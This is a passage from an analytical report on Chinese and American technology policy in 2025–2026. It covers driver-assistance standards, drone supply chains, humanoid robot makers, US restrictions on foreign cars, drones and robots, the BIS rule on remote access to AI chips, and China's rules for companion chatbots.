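Engineers call this kind of system Level 2, meaning that the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no driver within the area or conditions it was designed for. The danger of a good Level 2 system is that it works almost all the time, so people stop watching the road, which advertising had encouraged. China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance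 systems* gives the phrase "zero takeover" as an example of the marketing that regulators wanted to curb.

In April 2025 the industry ministry called in representatives of the carmakers. It told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do, to test software thoroughly before sending it to cars, and to stop trying out unfinished features on customers. The restriction on updates probably slows fleet learning, because companies that update their software less often get fewer chances to see where it fails. It still seems reasonable, since carmakers can keep collecting driving clips between updates and customers never agreed to test unfinished software.

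The September 2025 draft of a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems stated that they are not autonomous driving. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has separate requirements for systems that work in a single lane, those that also change lanes, and NOA. Manufacturers will have to record data, explain the system to buyers and train them to use it. In the SU7 case, the public largely had to rely on the manufacturer's account of the crash. The recorded data should make it easier to find out why a car crashed without relying on such an account.

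A second mandatory standard, for Levels 3 and 4, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary one from 2024, according to TechNode. It covers passenger cars, goods vehicles and remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps a stuck car. The draft required a car to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, EVMagz reported. Fatal crashes are too rare per kilometre driven for a regulator to check this by counting deaths before a model goes on sale, so much will depend on how demanding the tests and simulations are.

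The ministry issued its first Level 3 permits in December 2025, to one model from Changan and one from Arcfox, a BAIC brand. The Changan car could drive itself only in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and the Arcfox only on certain roads in Beijing, at up to 80.

The phone agents in the Doubao dispute still operate under a protocol that ByteDance wrote for itself. Cars will have binding state rules 21 months after the SU7 crash, probably because the harm from the crash was much easier to see.

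### Drones: a consumer product at the front

DJI's drones have used a simple kind of embodied AI for years. They hold their position in wind, avoid trees, follow a cyclist and fly home when the battery runs low. Estimates of DJI's share of the world market vary, and Kyiv Independent's *Little by little away from China* gives 75 percent "by some counts". Dedrone, an American company that makes drone detectors, found that DJI made 83.48 percent of the drones it detected in 2025, according to The Drone Girl (2025). Dedrone's detectors work largely in conflict zones in Europe, the Middle East and Asia, so the figure is a better guide to which drones are flown there than to sales. It is probably somewhat biased towards DJI, since a mass-produced drone has a familiar radio signal and one that a soldier assembled in a workshop may not.

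One way soldiers use consumer technology is to buy the finished product. DJI's Mavic, a folding camera drone for hobbyists and photographers, lets an infantry unit see over the next hill. The Cipher Brief reports that a Ukrainian commander called it "the king of battle" and that Ukraine was reportedly buying up to 30 percent of DJI's Mavic output by 2023. DJI had suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and says it opposes military use, but people can buy the drones through third parties.

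The second is to buy the parts. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through video goggles, needs four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a flight controller, the small circuit board that keeps it level. Hobbyists have raced these drones for years, and the same parts can be used to build drones that carry explosives. RUSI (2025), a British defence research institute, describes Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors as ubiquitous in FPV drones, and notes that interceptor drones often use the same motors as small reconnaissance drones. Engineers can then add a small computer that recognises a target and steers the last stretch without a pilot, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. This software need not be Chinese, but cheap Chinese hardware makes it worth developing.

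Ukraine's experience shows that a country can reduce its dependence on Chinese drone parts, though Ukraine has not ended it. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, cites a report in which nearly 97 percent of Ukrainian drone producers named China as a primary source of imports. China's share of Ukraine's drone-related imports by value fell only from 97 percent in the first year of the war to about 89 percent in the first half of 2024, even though Beijing had restricted exports of key parts. Then Ukrainian companies began making their own frames, controllers and motors. *Ukraine has reached a new stage in drone production*, published by The Public, reports that by 2025 Chinese components made up about 38 percent of the drones Ukraine produced.

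These figures measure different things, and the fall is probably less steep than it looks. A motor wound in Kyiv counts as Ukrainian, but its magnets contain neodymium, which comes mostly from Chinese refineries. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, warns that the industry's foundations could still disappear "with a signature on an export license in Beijing". Batteries also remain mostly Chinese. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* reports that China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and over 70 percent of its graphite anode material. It also finds that a handful of Western factories make the specialty semiconductors for drones' power amplifiers and infrared detectors, so the dependence is partly mutual.

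### Who buys humanoid robots

At least 140 Chinese companies made complete humanoid robots in 2025 and released over 330 products, Global Times reported from an official blue book. The book values China's embodied AI market at about 915 billion yuan. AgiBot, which has since become the world's largest humanoid maker, had revenue of 1.05 billion yuan in 2025. Humanoids must therefore be a tiny part of the 915 billion yuan, with other machines making up the rest.

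Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, over 97 percent of them from Chinese vendors, according to *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that relays Chinese reporting. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, 86 percent of them from the five largest makers, all Chinese, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000. By Counterpoint's count, makers outside the top five shipped about 3,000 robots in total. Even if the 135 or so smaller Chinese firms shipped all of those, they would have averaged about 23 each in six months.

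American companies make far fewer humanoid robots than Chinese companies. Unitree alone made more in 2025 than Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics together, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in VietNamNet's *Công ty Trung Quốc tham vọng xuất xưởng 20.000 robot hình người* (2026).

Unitree's reported production exceeds its shipments. It shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Unitree Ranks No.1 Globally in Humanoid Robot Shipments*, but produced 6,500 of its G1 model alone that year, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). By August 2026 it had built about 18,000 humanoids. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 56 percent to 1.82 billion yuan ($273 million), according to *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026* (Chen, 2026). Unitree is also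 profitable, which is unusual among robot start-ups. Its net profit more than tripled to 387 million yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

Unitree reached its position by selling robots at low prices. It launched the G1 in 2024 at 99,000 yuan (about $14,000) and a lighter model, the R1, in 2025 at 39,900 yuan. Its revenue is consistent with those prices. It took in about 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, which is at most 165,000 yuan per humanoid sold, and less once its many sales of four-legged robots are excluded. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and can lift only two or three kilograms with each arm, which limits its use in factories.

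Demand for humanoid robots now comes mainly from entertainment, research and data production. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake these uses over the next five years. China accounts for more than 85 percent of world demand, by Smart Analytics Global's count. Many of the buyers there are probably universities, rental companies and data centres where people teach robots. Local governments support some of these buyers, so sales may partly reflect public policy.

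Unitree's best-known demonstration was at the state broadcaster's New Year gala in February 2026, where its G1 robots performed kung fu routines and somersaults from trampolines. The company said that the kung fu was fully autonomous and that one robot's fall was part of the script. Patrick Zhang, a technology analyst quoted by VietNamNet, noted that a stage gives a robot a flat floor, steady lighting and controlled airflow. A robot that is autonomous in this sense can perform a rehearsed routine without a person steering it, but may still be unable to do an everyday task such as clearing a table.

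There is much less evidence that humanoids do useful work. UBTECH, the robot maker backed by the city of Liuzhou, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its humanoids were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. That is a respectable 72 parts an hour, but only about eight months of full-time work for one person. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robots were not yet doing a material amount of work in its factories. China ships far more humanoids than any other country, but nobody has yet shown a large lead in getting them to do a job.

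In November 2025 a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries, and warned that a flood of near-identical products could crowd out research. Hao Chen expects that if the technical problems get solved, the sector will follow solar panels and electric cars, with falling prices, too many factories and a surge of exports. He thinks any correction would come from a political signal in Beijing, since fiscal strain alone is unlikely to force one. Investors have shown little caution. Unitree's share sale in August valued the company at around 61 billion yuan, about 25 times its annual revenue at this year's pace.

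### Cheap bodies and missing control models

One argument for a Chinese advantage in humanoid robots is that the country's car and drone suppliers already make similar parts. Each joint of a humanoid contains a motor, a gearbox (or reducer), a position sensor and the electronics that drive the motor. The robot also needs batteries, cameras and a sensor for balance. Electric cars use batteries, magnets, power electronics and cameras, and drones use small motors, speed controllers and balance sensors. Suppliers that already make these by the million can adapt them for a robot quickly, and an engineer in Shenzhen can get a modified part within days. The car and drone businesses also overlap. BYD bought a stake in DJI's automotive subsidiary in 2024, according to a note in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026).

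An executive of a Shenzhen robot company told the state broadcaster CCTV that more than 90 percent of the key parts in its humanoid come from China, according to Sputnik. MERICS, however, has warned about imported high-end components. Both can be true, since the remaining parts may include the most precise gearboxes and the best chips. The company also has an incentive to count parts in a way that makes the domestic share look high.

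The harder problem is control. Hao Chen says a robot on a production line has to measure distances precisely, predict where moving objects are going and react to hazards in real time. Language models learn from text, so they provide little of this ability. He adds that robot hands still can't match human ones, but he considers the models "even more fundamentally" a constraint. Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree and so has an interest in praising hardware, said at a Beijing conference in August 2025 that the hardware was already good enough and that AI models were holding the industry back.

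The gala routine demonstrates the easier part of robot control. Engineers can train balance, running and somersaults in simulation, through trial and error with thousands of virtual robots, because physics software accurately models a rigid body on a hard floor. It is much worse at modelling a hand closing on a wet cloth or a loose cable, so for those tasks developers need recordings of real attempts, including the robot's sensor readings, the commands sent to its motors and the results. The internet has almost no such recordings, so companies pay people to steer robots through chores, which is part of what Counterpoint means by data production.

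Carmakers get driving recordings almost free because their customers pay to drive the cars. A humanoid robot that can't do useful work has no such customers, so somebody has to pay for every hour of data. A thousand people each steering a robot for 2,000 hours a year would produce 2 million hours of recordings. A million cars driven for an hour a day would produce as much in two days. A strong supply chain reduces the cost of the robot but not the wages of the person steering it.

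Cheap robot bodies still help. More laboratories can afford to experiment, breaking a robot matters less, and once someone has a good control model, the companies that can build 100,000 robots will gain the most from it. But these laboratories can be in any country. Ars Technica (2026) reports that American researchers use Unitree's humanoids for work that includes experimental robot surgery. China's hardware may therefore have sped up American research on control models too, at least until the summer of 2026.

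### American limits on cars, drones and robots

The United States has treated all these products as security risks, starting with cars. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles, which it defines as cars that communicate through mobile networks, satellites or similar links. That includes almost any new car. From model year 2027, carmakers may not sell passenger cars in the United States with communications software or self-driving software from companies tied to China or Russia. A similar ban on communications hardware takes effect in model year 2030. Also from model year 2027, a carmaker under Chinese control can't sell connected cars in the United States, even if it builds them there.

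The department's reasons were that cars record their surroundings and their owners' movements, and that someone with access to the software might interfere with many cars at once. Both concerns apply to the connection that fleet learning needs, through which cars upload clips and receive new software. Beijing has acted on the same worry. In 2021 the Chinese military kept Teslas off its sites, and new rules then required carmakers to store important data collected in China inside the country. So neither government wants the other country's carmakers to collect training data on its roads. The immediate effect on American buyers is small, because a 100 percent tariff already kept Chinese electric cars out, but Chinese driving systems lose the chance to train on American traffic.

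The rules for drones and robots are broader in one respect, because they apply to every foreign country. They use the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio. A product on the list can't get the approval it needs to be sold.

| Product | American rule | Whose products it restricts | What people can still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Commerce Department rule, January 2025 | Companies tied to China or Russia | Connected cars without the banned Chinese or Russian technology |
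| Drones | FCC listing, 22 December 2025, and tariffs from 3 September 2026 | Makers in any foreign country | Models approved earlier, and toys up to 150 grams |
| Mobile robots | FCC listing, 28 July 2026 | Makers in any foreign country | Models approved earlier, robots up to 4.4 pounds, and fixed robot arms |

The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) also sets a 100 percent tariff on drones over 25 kilograms, docking stations and any drone with a thermal camera, and a 25 percent tariff on smaller drones, with lower rates for several allies. The FCC is considering a ban on further imports of "military-grade" drones it has already approved, which would include many models used for farming, inspection and rescue work, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*. Most drones remain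 on sale for now, according to Digital Camera World's *DJI drone ban*.

DJI is contesting US restrictions with mixed results. In August 2026 a US appeals court told a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belongs on the Pentagon's list of companies that support China's military, saying the government had given no public reason for believing that DJI contributes to China's defence industry (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). In November the Pentagon opposed requests by DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel for the FCC to reconsider its ban (Cooper, 2026, *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*).

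There is firmer public evidence that home robots can be insecure. The decision behind the robot listing cites a case in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The case is a strong argument for security standards but a weaker one for singling out foreign-made robots, since a carelessly programmed American robot vacuum would be just as easy to break into.

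FCC (2026) says the robot restrictions don't affect purchases by federal agencies or devices that people already own, so American laboratories can keep their Unitree robots and buy more of the approved models. They won't be able to buy better versions when those come out, unless the Pentagon exempts them. The FCC added exemptions to its drone and robot bans in November, according to *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026).

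The restrictions can also affect American manufacturers that use foreign parts. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* explains that a robot counts as foreign unless it is manufactured in the United States and more than 65 percent of its components by cost are American, rising to 75 percent in 2029. A start-up that assembles a humanoid in California from Chinese motors and batteries could therefore need the same special approval as Unitree. According to the drone proclamation, many American manufacturers also rely heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and lithium-ion batteries. The proclamation delays the tariff on some of those parts until February 2027 to give American suppliers time to start making them.

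## The US rule on rented chips and the turn to Chinese chips

The American rules on cars, drones and robots limit what Chinese companies can sell in the United States. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted the American chips that Chinese AI developers rent in other countries, which they need far more than US sales of those products. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the restriction as an interim final rule, meaning that it takes effect before the comment period ends. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it came into force three days later, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

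### A limit of about 750 chips

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, so ByteDance can't avoid the limit by leasing through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

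TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 16,000 TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the number of H100s needed to reach the limit at 758. Nvidia's newer B300 is rated at about 54,000 TPP, so 223 of them are enough.

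BIS calls these "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order now has US agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The new name doesn't change which chips the rule covers.

The limit is low for training a large model. If 758 H100s ran for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixteenth of what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. But a lab could still rent enough chips for smaller jobs without a licence, including the equivalent of the 512 H800s that DeepSeek used for the last stage of training R1, which come to about 8 million TPP.

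The legal duty falls on chip sellers and data centres, and their Chinese tenants don't have to apply for anything. A seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't stay under the limit by dividing one customer's chips among them.

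The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have never been exported. A Chinese company could therefore still rent thousands of chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk's analysts expect BIS to deal with this.

### How renting became the way around earlier controls

Earlier American controls dealt mainly with shipments of chips. The first, in October 2022, blocked sales of the best AI chips to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and also stopped sellers from shipping advanced chips to other countries for companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration announced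 that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and has now formally repealed it. In January 2026 the policy loosened for a time. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. A seller could ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026).

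Chinese companies could still rent American chips for most of this period. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity isn't an export, because the provider ships no chip, software or technology to the user. Data centres multiplied in South-East Asia, above all in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became regular top-ten importers of American AI chips.

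ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. They made up about a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. These estimates could easily be off by a lot, since ChinaTalk describes its figures as illustrative and in April put the overall share above a third. In its model, each ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so the six months in the title correspond to stopping roughly half of the rented compute.

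The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. BIS's announcement (2026) unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of a split within the government. The law firm also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule, because BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access and Congress hasn't passed that bill.

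Smuggling and intermediaries are also a problem. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and planned to rent capacity in Malaysia.

### The exemption for shopping and video feeds

The rule doesn't apply to computing for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products a person sees next. BIS's reason is that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The definition, which WilmerHale quotes, covers a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content, and excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing and its checks, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI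 Chips* (2026).

On paper, the exemption does not cover language models. It allows ByteDance to rent 10,000 H100s in Johor to rank videos on TikTok. But if ByteDance switches 1,000 of them to training Doubao at night, the data centre needs a licence, because those chips total about 16 million TPP and the exemption excludes that use.

The line is hard to enforce because the same chip can rank videos or train a chatbot, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer it describes as having a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. TikTok needs a lot of computing for recommendations, so some of that capacity presumably qualifies for the exemption, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of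 the exemption could make it a loophole big enough for "a Mack truck". The two uses can also overlap technically. In 2025 Kuaishou published a recommender called OneRec that generates a list of videos much as a language model generates words. A system like that would probably still qualify, because the videos it lists already exist.

A consumer platform could also free chips in China for training, without breaking the rule, by running more of its recommendations on chips abroad. The gain is probably small, since TikTok's recommendations presumably run mostly outside China already, and Chinese data rules make it hard to move Douyin's abroad. Moonshot and Z.ai have no video feed, so the exemption doesn't help them.

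Even platforms can't rely on the exemption yet. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict it. According to the introduction, data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

### Delayed models and moved budgets

The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, and most of what is known about its effects comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. Some may have reason to exaggerate the damage if they hope for a softer rule.

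Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the model was already behind schedule, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. This suggests that Z.ai had been relying on distillation to some extent. The chip rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

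Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training chips and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would have been due in January 2027 at the usual pace, but one source thought it could slip to around the middle of that year. Moonshot has stepped up its search for chips to rent in Europe, but the rule applies there too, so this would help only if European data centres get licences or Moonshot stays under the limit.

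The consumer companies have more ways to adapt. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that all three are moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware. Huawei is likely to remain its largest Chinese supplier, and more of the money may go to Enflame, a chip designer that Tencent backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they settle the amounts.

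Half of 30 billion yuan is 15 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion, which is modest for a company that invested 81.4 billion yuan in a single quarter. If Alibaba and ByteDance each moved a similar amount, Chinese chipmakers would gain about 45 billion yuan, or nearly $7 billion, from the three companies.

Chinese chips can't replace everything the companies lose. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. One of Reuters' sources expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026, but Tencent has told investors that its spending will stay near its peak through 2027. Banks are reconsidering a $1.2 billion loan for what would be ByteDance's largest data centre outside China, according to a Bloomberg report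 relayed by 聯合新聞網.

### Can consumer companies finance a Chinese chip industry?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls create customers for the Chinese chipmakers that the United States most wants to hold back. The size of China's consumer companies could matter a great deal here.

A new chip is expensive to design, and its first version is usually worse than the established one, so the designer needs customers who will buy it anyway. If a chip and its software cost 5 billion yuan to develop, the development cost per chip is 100,000 yuan when 50,000 are sold and 10,000 yuan when 500,000 are sold. Early customers' engineers also find faults and adapt their programs to the chip, which makes it easier for later customers to use. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can place large orders and have many engineers who can do this work. Analysts expected ByteDance's spending to help several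 smaller designers too, with Iluvatar CoreX best placed among them (Liu, 2026, *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*).

Their work also suits weaker chips, because a company answering millions of chatbot users can spread the requests over many separate servers, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange results constantly. DeepSeek published software on 1 December 2026 for running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Global Times reports that one Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. A card that stayed equally busy all year would bring in about a million yuan. Few cards stay that busy, but the figure suggests that companies can already serve customers on Chinese chips at a reasonable cost.

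Chinese chipmakers lack production capacity more than money. They can't meet demand, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has had trouble expanding. More orders may therefore raise prices and lengthen waiting lists before output grows much. Over several years, the profits could pay for new factories, but those factories need equipment that American controls also restrict.

The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their chip designs made by foreign foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC. Foundries used to have several ways to show that a chip wasn't a restricted data centre chip, and BIS has closed some of these for Chinese designers. Reuters reported that TSMC suspended some orders and was steering Chinese designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung also paused shipments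 to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips in the end, but the agency's licence reviews have become much slower.

ByteDance was hoping to have its own chip ready within months, and the American company Qualcomm was helping it secure foundry capacity, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*. Shi Yunfeng, who leads ByteDance's AI chip team, has since submitted his resignation, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026).

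The companies are also splitting their orders. Alibaba favours T-Head, Tencent backs Enflame and ByteDance is designing its own chips, so each design gets fewer of the orders that would make it cheaper. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has developed FlagOS, software that lets one model run on many kinds of chip. It already supports 35 chips from 21 makers, which shows how divided the market is.

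The consumer companies preferred Nvidia when they had a choice. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents that came out in the US House of Representatives. The chips would have added almost as much computing power as all the large clusters that Chinese companies were renting, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The companies buy from Chinese chipmakers largely because the US government keeps them from buying from Nvidia.

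The critics are probably right that the rule will increase the revenue of Chinese chip designers. Their argument is weaker if they mean that it will soon help China train better models, because in 2027, at least, the companies seem likely to have fewer and worse chips than they would have had without the rule.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Several Chinese companies have already trained models without Nvidia. The table combines reports from Global Times and the companies' own statements.

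| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Chips used |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | 50,000 Chinese accelerators |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | 36 billion | Chinese chips, number not public |
| Next Qwen model, still in training | Alibaba | not public | Alibaba's own chips, number not public |

China Telecom streamed the control screens of its training system live for three days in late November. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei redesigned parts of the model to suit the Ascend chips, which are good at multiplying large tables of numbers but weaker at other operations. This raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent. Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance said that his team would train models larger than Seed-OSS on Chinese chips. According to Global Times, Alibaba told investors that T-Head will start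 mass-producing two more chips, the V900 and the J900, in 2027.

These runs show that Chinese chips can train a model with more than a trillion parameters from start to finish. People doubted this not long ago, because one failed chip can interrupt a run and Chinese hardware had a reputation for failing.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 doesn't show that Chinese chips train models as well as Nvidia's. Nobody has published how long its training took, how often the run stopped or how many H100s would have done the same work. On paper, a 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, four-fifths as many as an H100. If Meituan's 50,000 chips were that fast, they equalled about 40,000 H100s. It would take about 30 clusters of that size to match the 1.2 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk counts in rented clusters.

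The accounts of these runs also don't rule out that a company tested its ideas or produced synthetic training data on Nvidia chips before the final run. The models aren't among China's best, so they are weak evidence about training frontier models. Alibaba's next Qwen will be a better test if it is a flagship and Alibaba explains which parts of the training ran on its own chips.

China can't necessarily make the chips its companies design. In 2025, the research firm TechInsights took apart Ascend 910C processors and found silicon from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. A model trained on 8,192 of these processors is therefore little evidence of how many China could produce without foreign suppliers.

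### Dearer memory and cheap phones

Spending on AI also harms part of China's consumer technology industry. Phones, computers and AI servers all need memory chips, and most of the world's supply comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron. Micron estimates that the high-bandwidth memory used in AI servers takes about three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory. When memory makers switch production to serve AI data centres, which pay more, phone makers have to compete for the remaining supply.

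Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most, because memory is a larger part of their cost. Suppose a phone that costs $150 to make contains $25 of memory, and one that costs $1,000 to make contains $60. If memory prices double, the first costs 17 percent more to make and the second 6 percent more. Makers of cheap phones will probably have to raise their prices or offer fewer models, and many people will presumably keep their old phones longer. Chinese brands such as Xiaomi sell a large share of the world's cheap phones, especially in India, South-East Asia and Africa.

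The shortage probably won't reduce the use of chatbots much, because the model runs in a data centre and an old phone can show the answer. Assistants that run a model on the phone itself will spread less easily, since the model alone needs several gigabytes of memory. They would also have done some of the data-centre work that makes memory so scarce.

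## China's rules on companion chatbots

Chinese companies face American limits on the computing power they can put into their chatbots and Chinese rules on what those chatbots may do. In 2026, Chinese regulators turned their attention to chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers.

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a boyfriend or a dead grandmother, and may talk to the same person for years. The user or the developer writes a description of the character. The software passes this to a language model along with notes on earlier conversations, so that the personality stays the same. Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao all let people create such characters until the summer of 2026. (The companies called them "agents", although they only talk.)

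Companion chatbots seem to be unusually popular in China. In a 2025 online survey of 7,027 people, 28.7 percent of chatbot users in China had tried a social chatbot, compared with 14.5 percent in South Africa, 9.2 percent in the United States and 5.9 percent in Germany, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

### What providers must do

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules on 27 December 2025. The CAC and four other government bodies adopted the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules are officially titled the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, where "anthropomorphic" means humanlike.

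The rules apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character and way of talking and offer sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. A maths tutor is exempt, for example, but might not be if a teenager confides in it every night. The final text lists care, companionship and support as examples of emotional interaction, but doesn't specify how long or how often it must happen to count as sustained.

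Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft China's technical standards, had proposed a test under which a conversation would count as emotional if it met at least two of three conditions: emotion-recognition software is running, its results affect the replies, and the replies follow a structured empathetic style. Even this test could cover a customer service bot that detects anger and apologises.

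Providers must make clear to users that they are talking to AI, not a person. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users of all ages of the time. For users who seem dependent, the rules separately require a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, repeating that the replies come from AI. Some summaries, including Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), present the two-hour reminder as a measure for these users rather than for everyone. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation.

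If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly signals that they intend to kill or harm themselves, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to ask users for their ages and contacts when they register.

Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Providers must also identify minors and move them to a mode in which parents can block characters, limit spending and see a summary of use. Providers must file a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the assessment.

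The fines are small. Regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. ByteDance earned that much roughly every 25 seconds in the first half of 2026. But regulators can also order a provider to close the service, and penalties under other laws still apply.

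### Changes between the draft and the final rules

The CAC changed a good deal after the consultation. The table compares the December draft with the version now in force.

| Subject | Draft | Final version |
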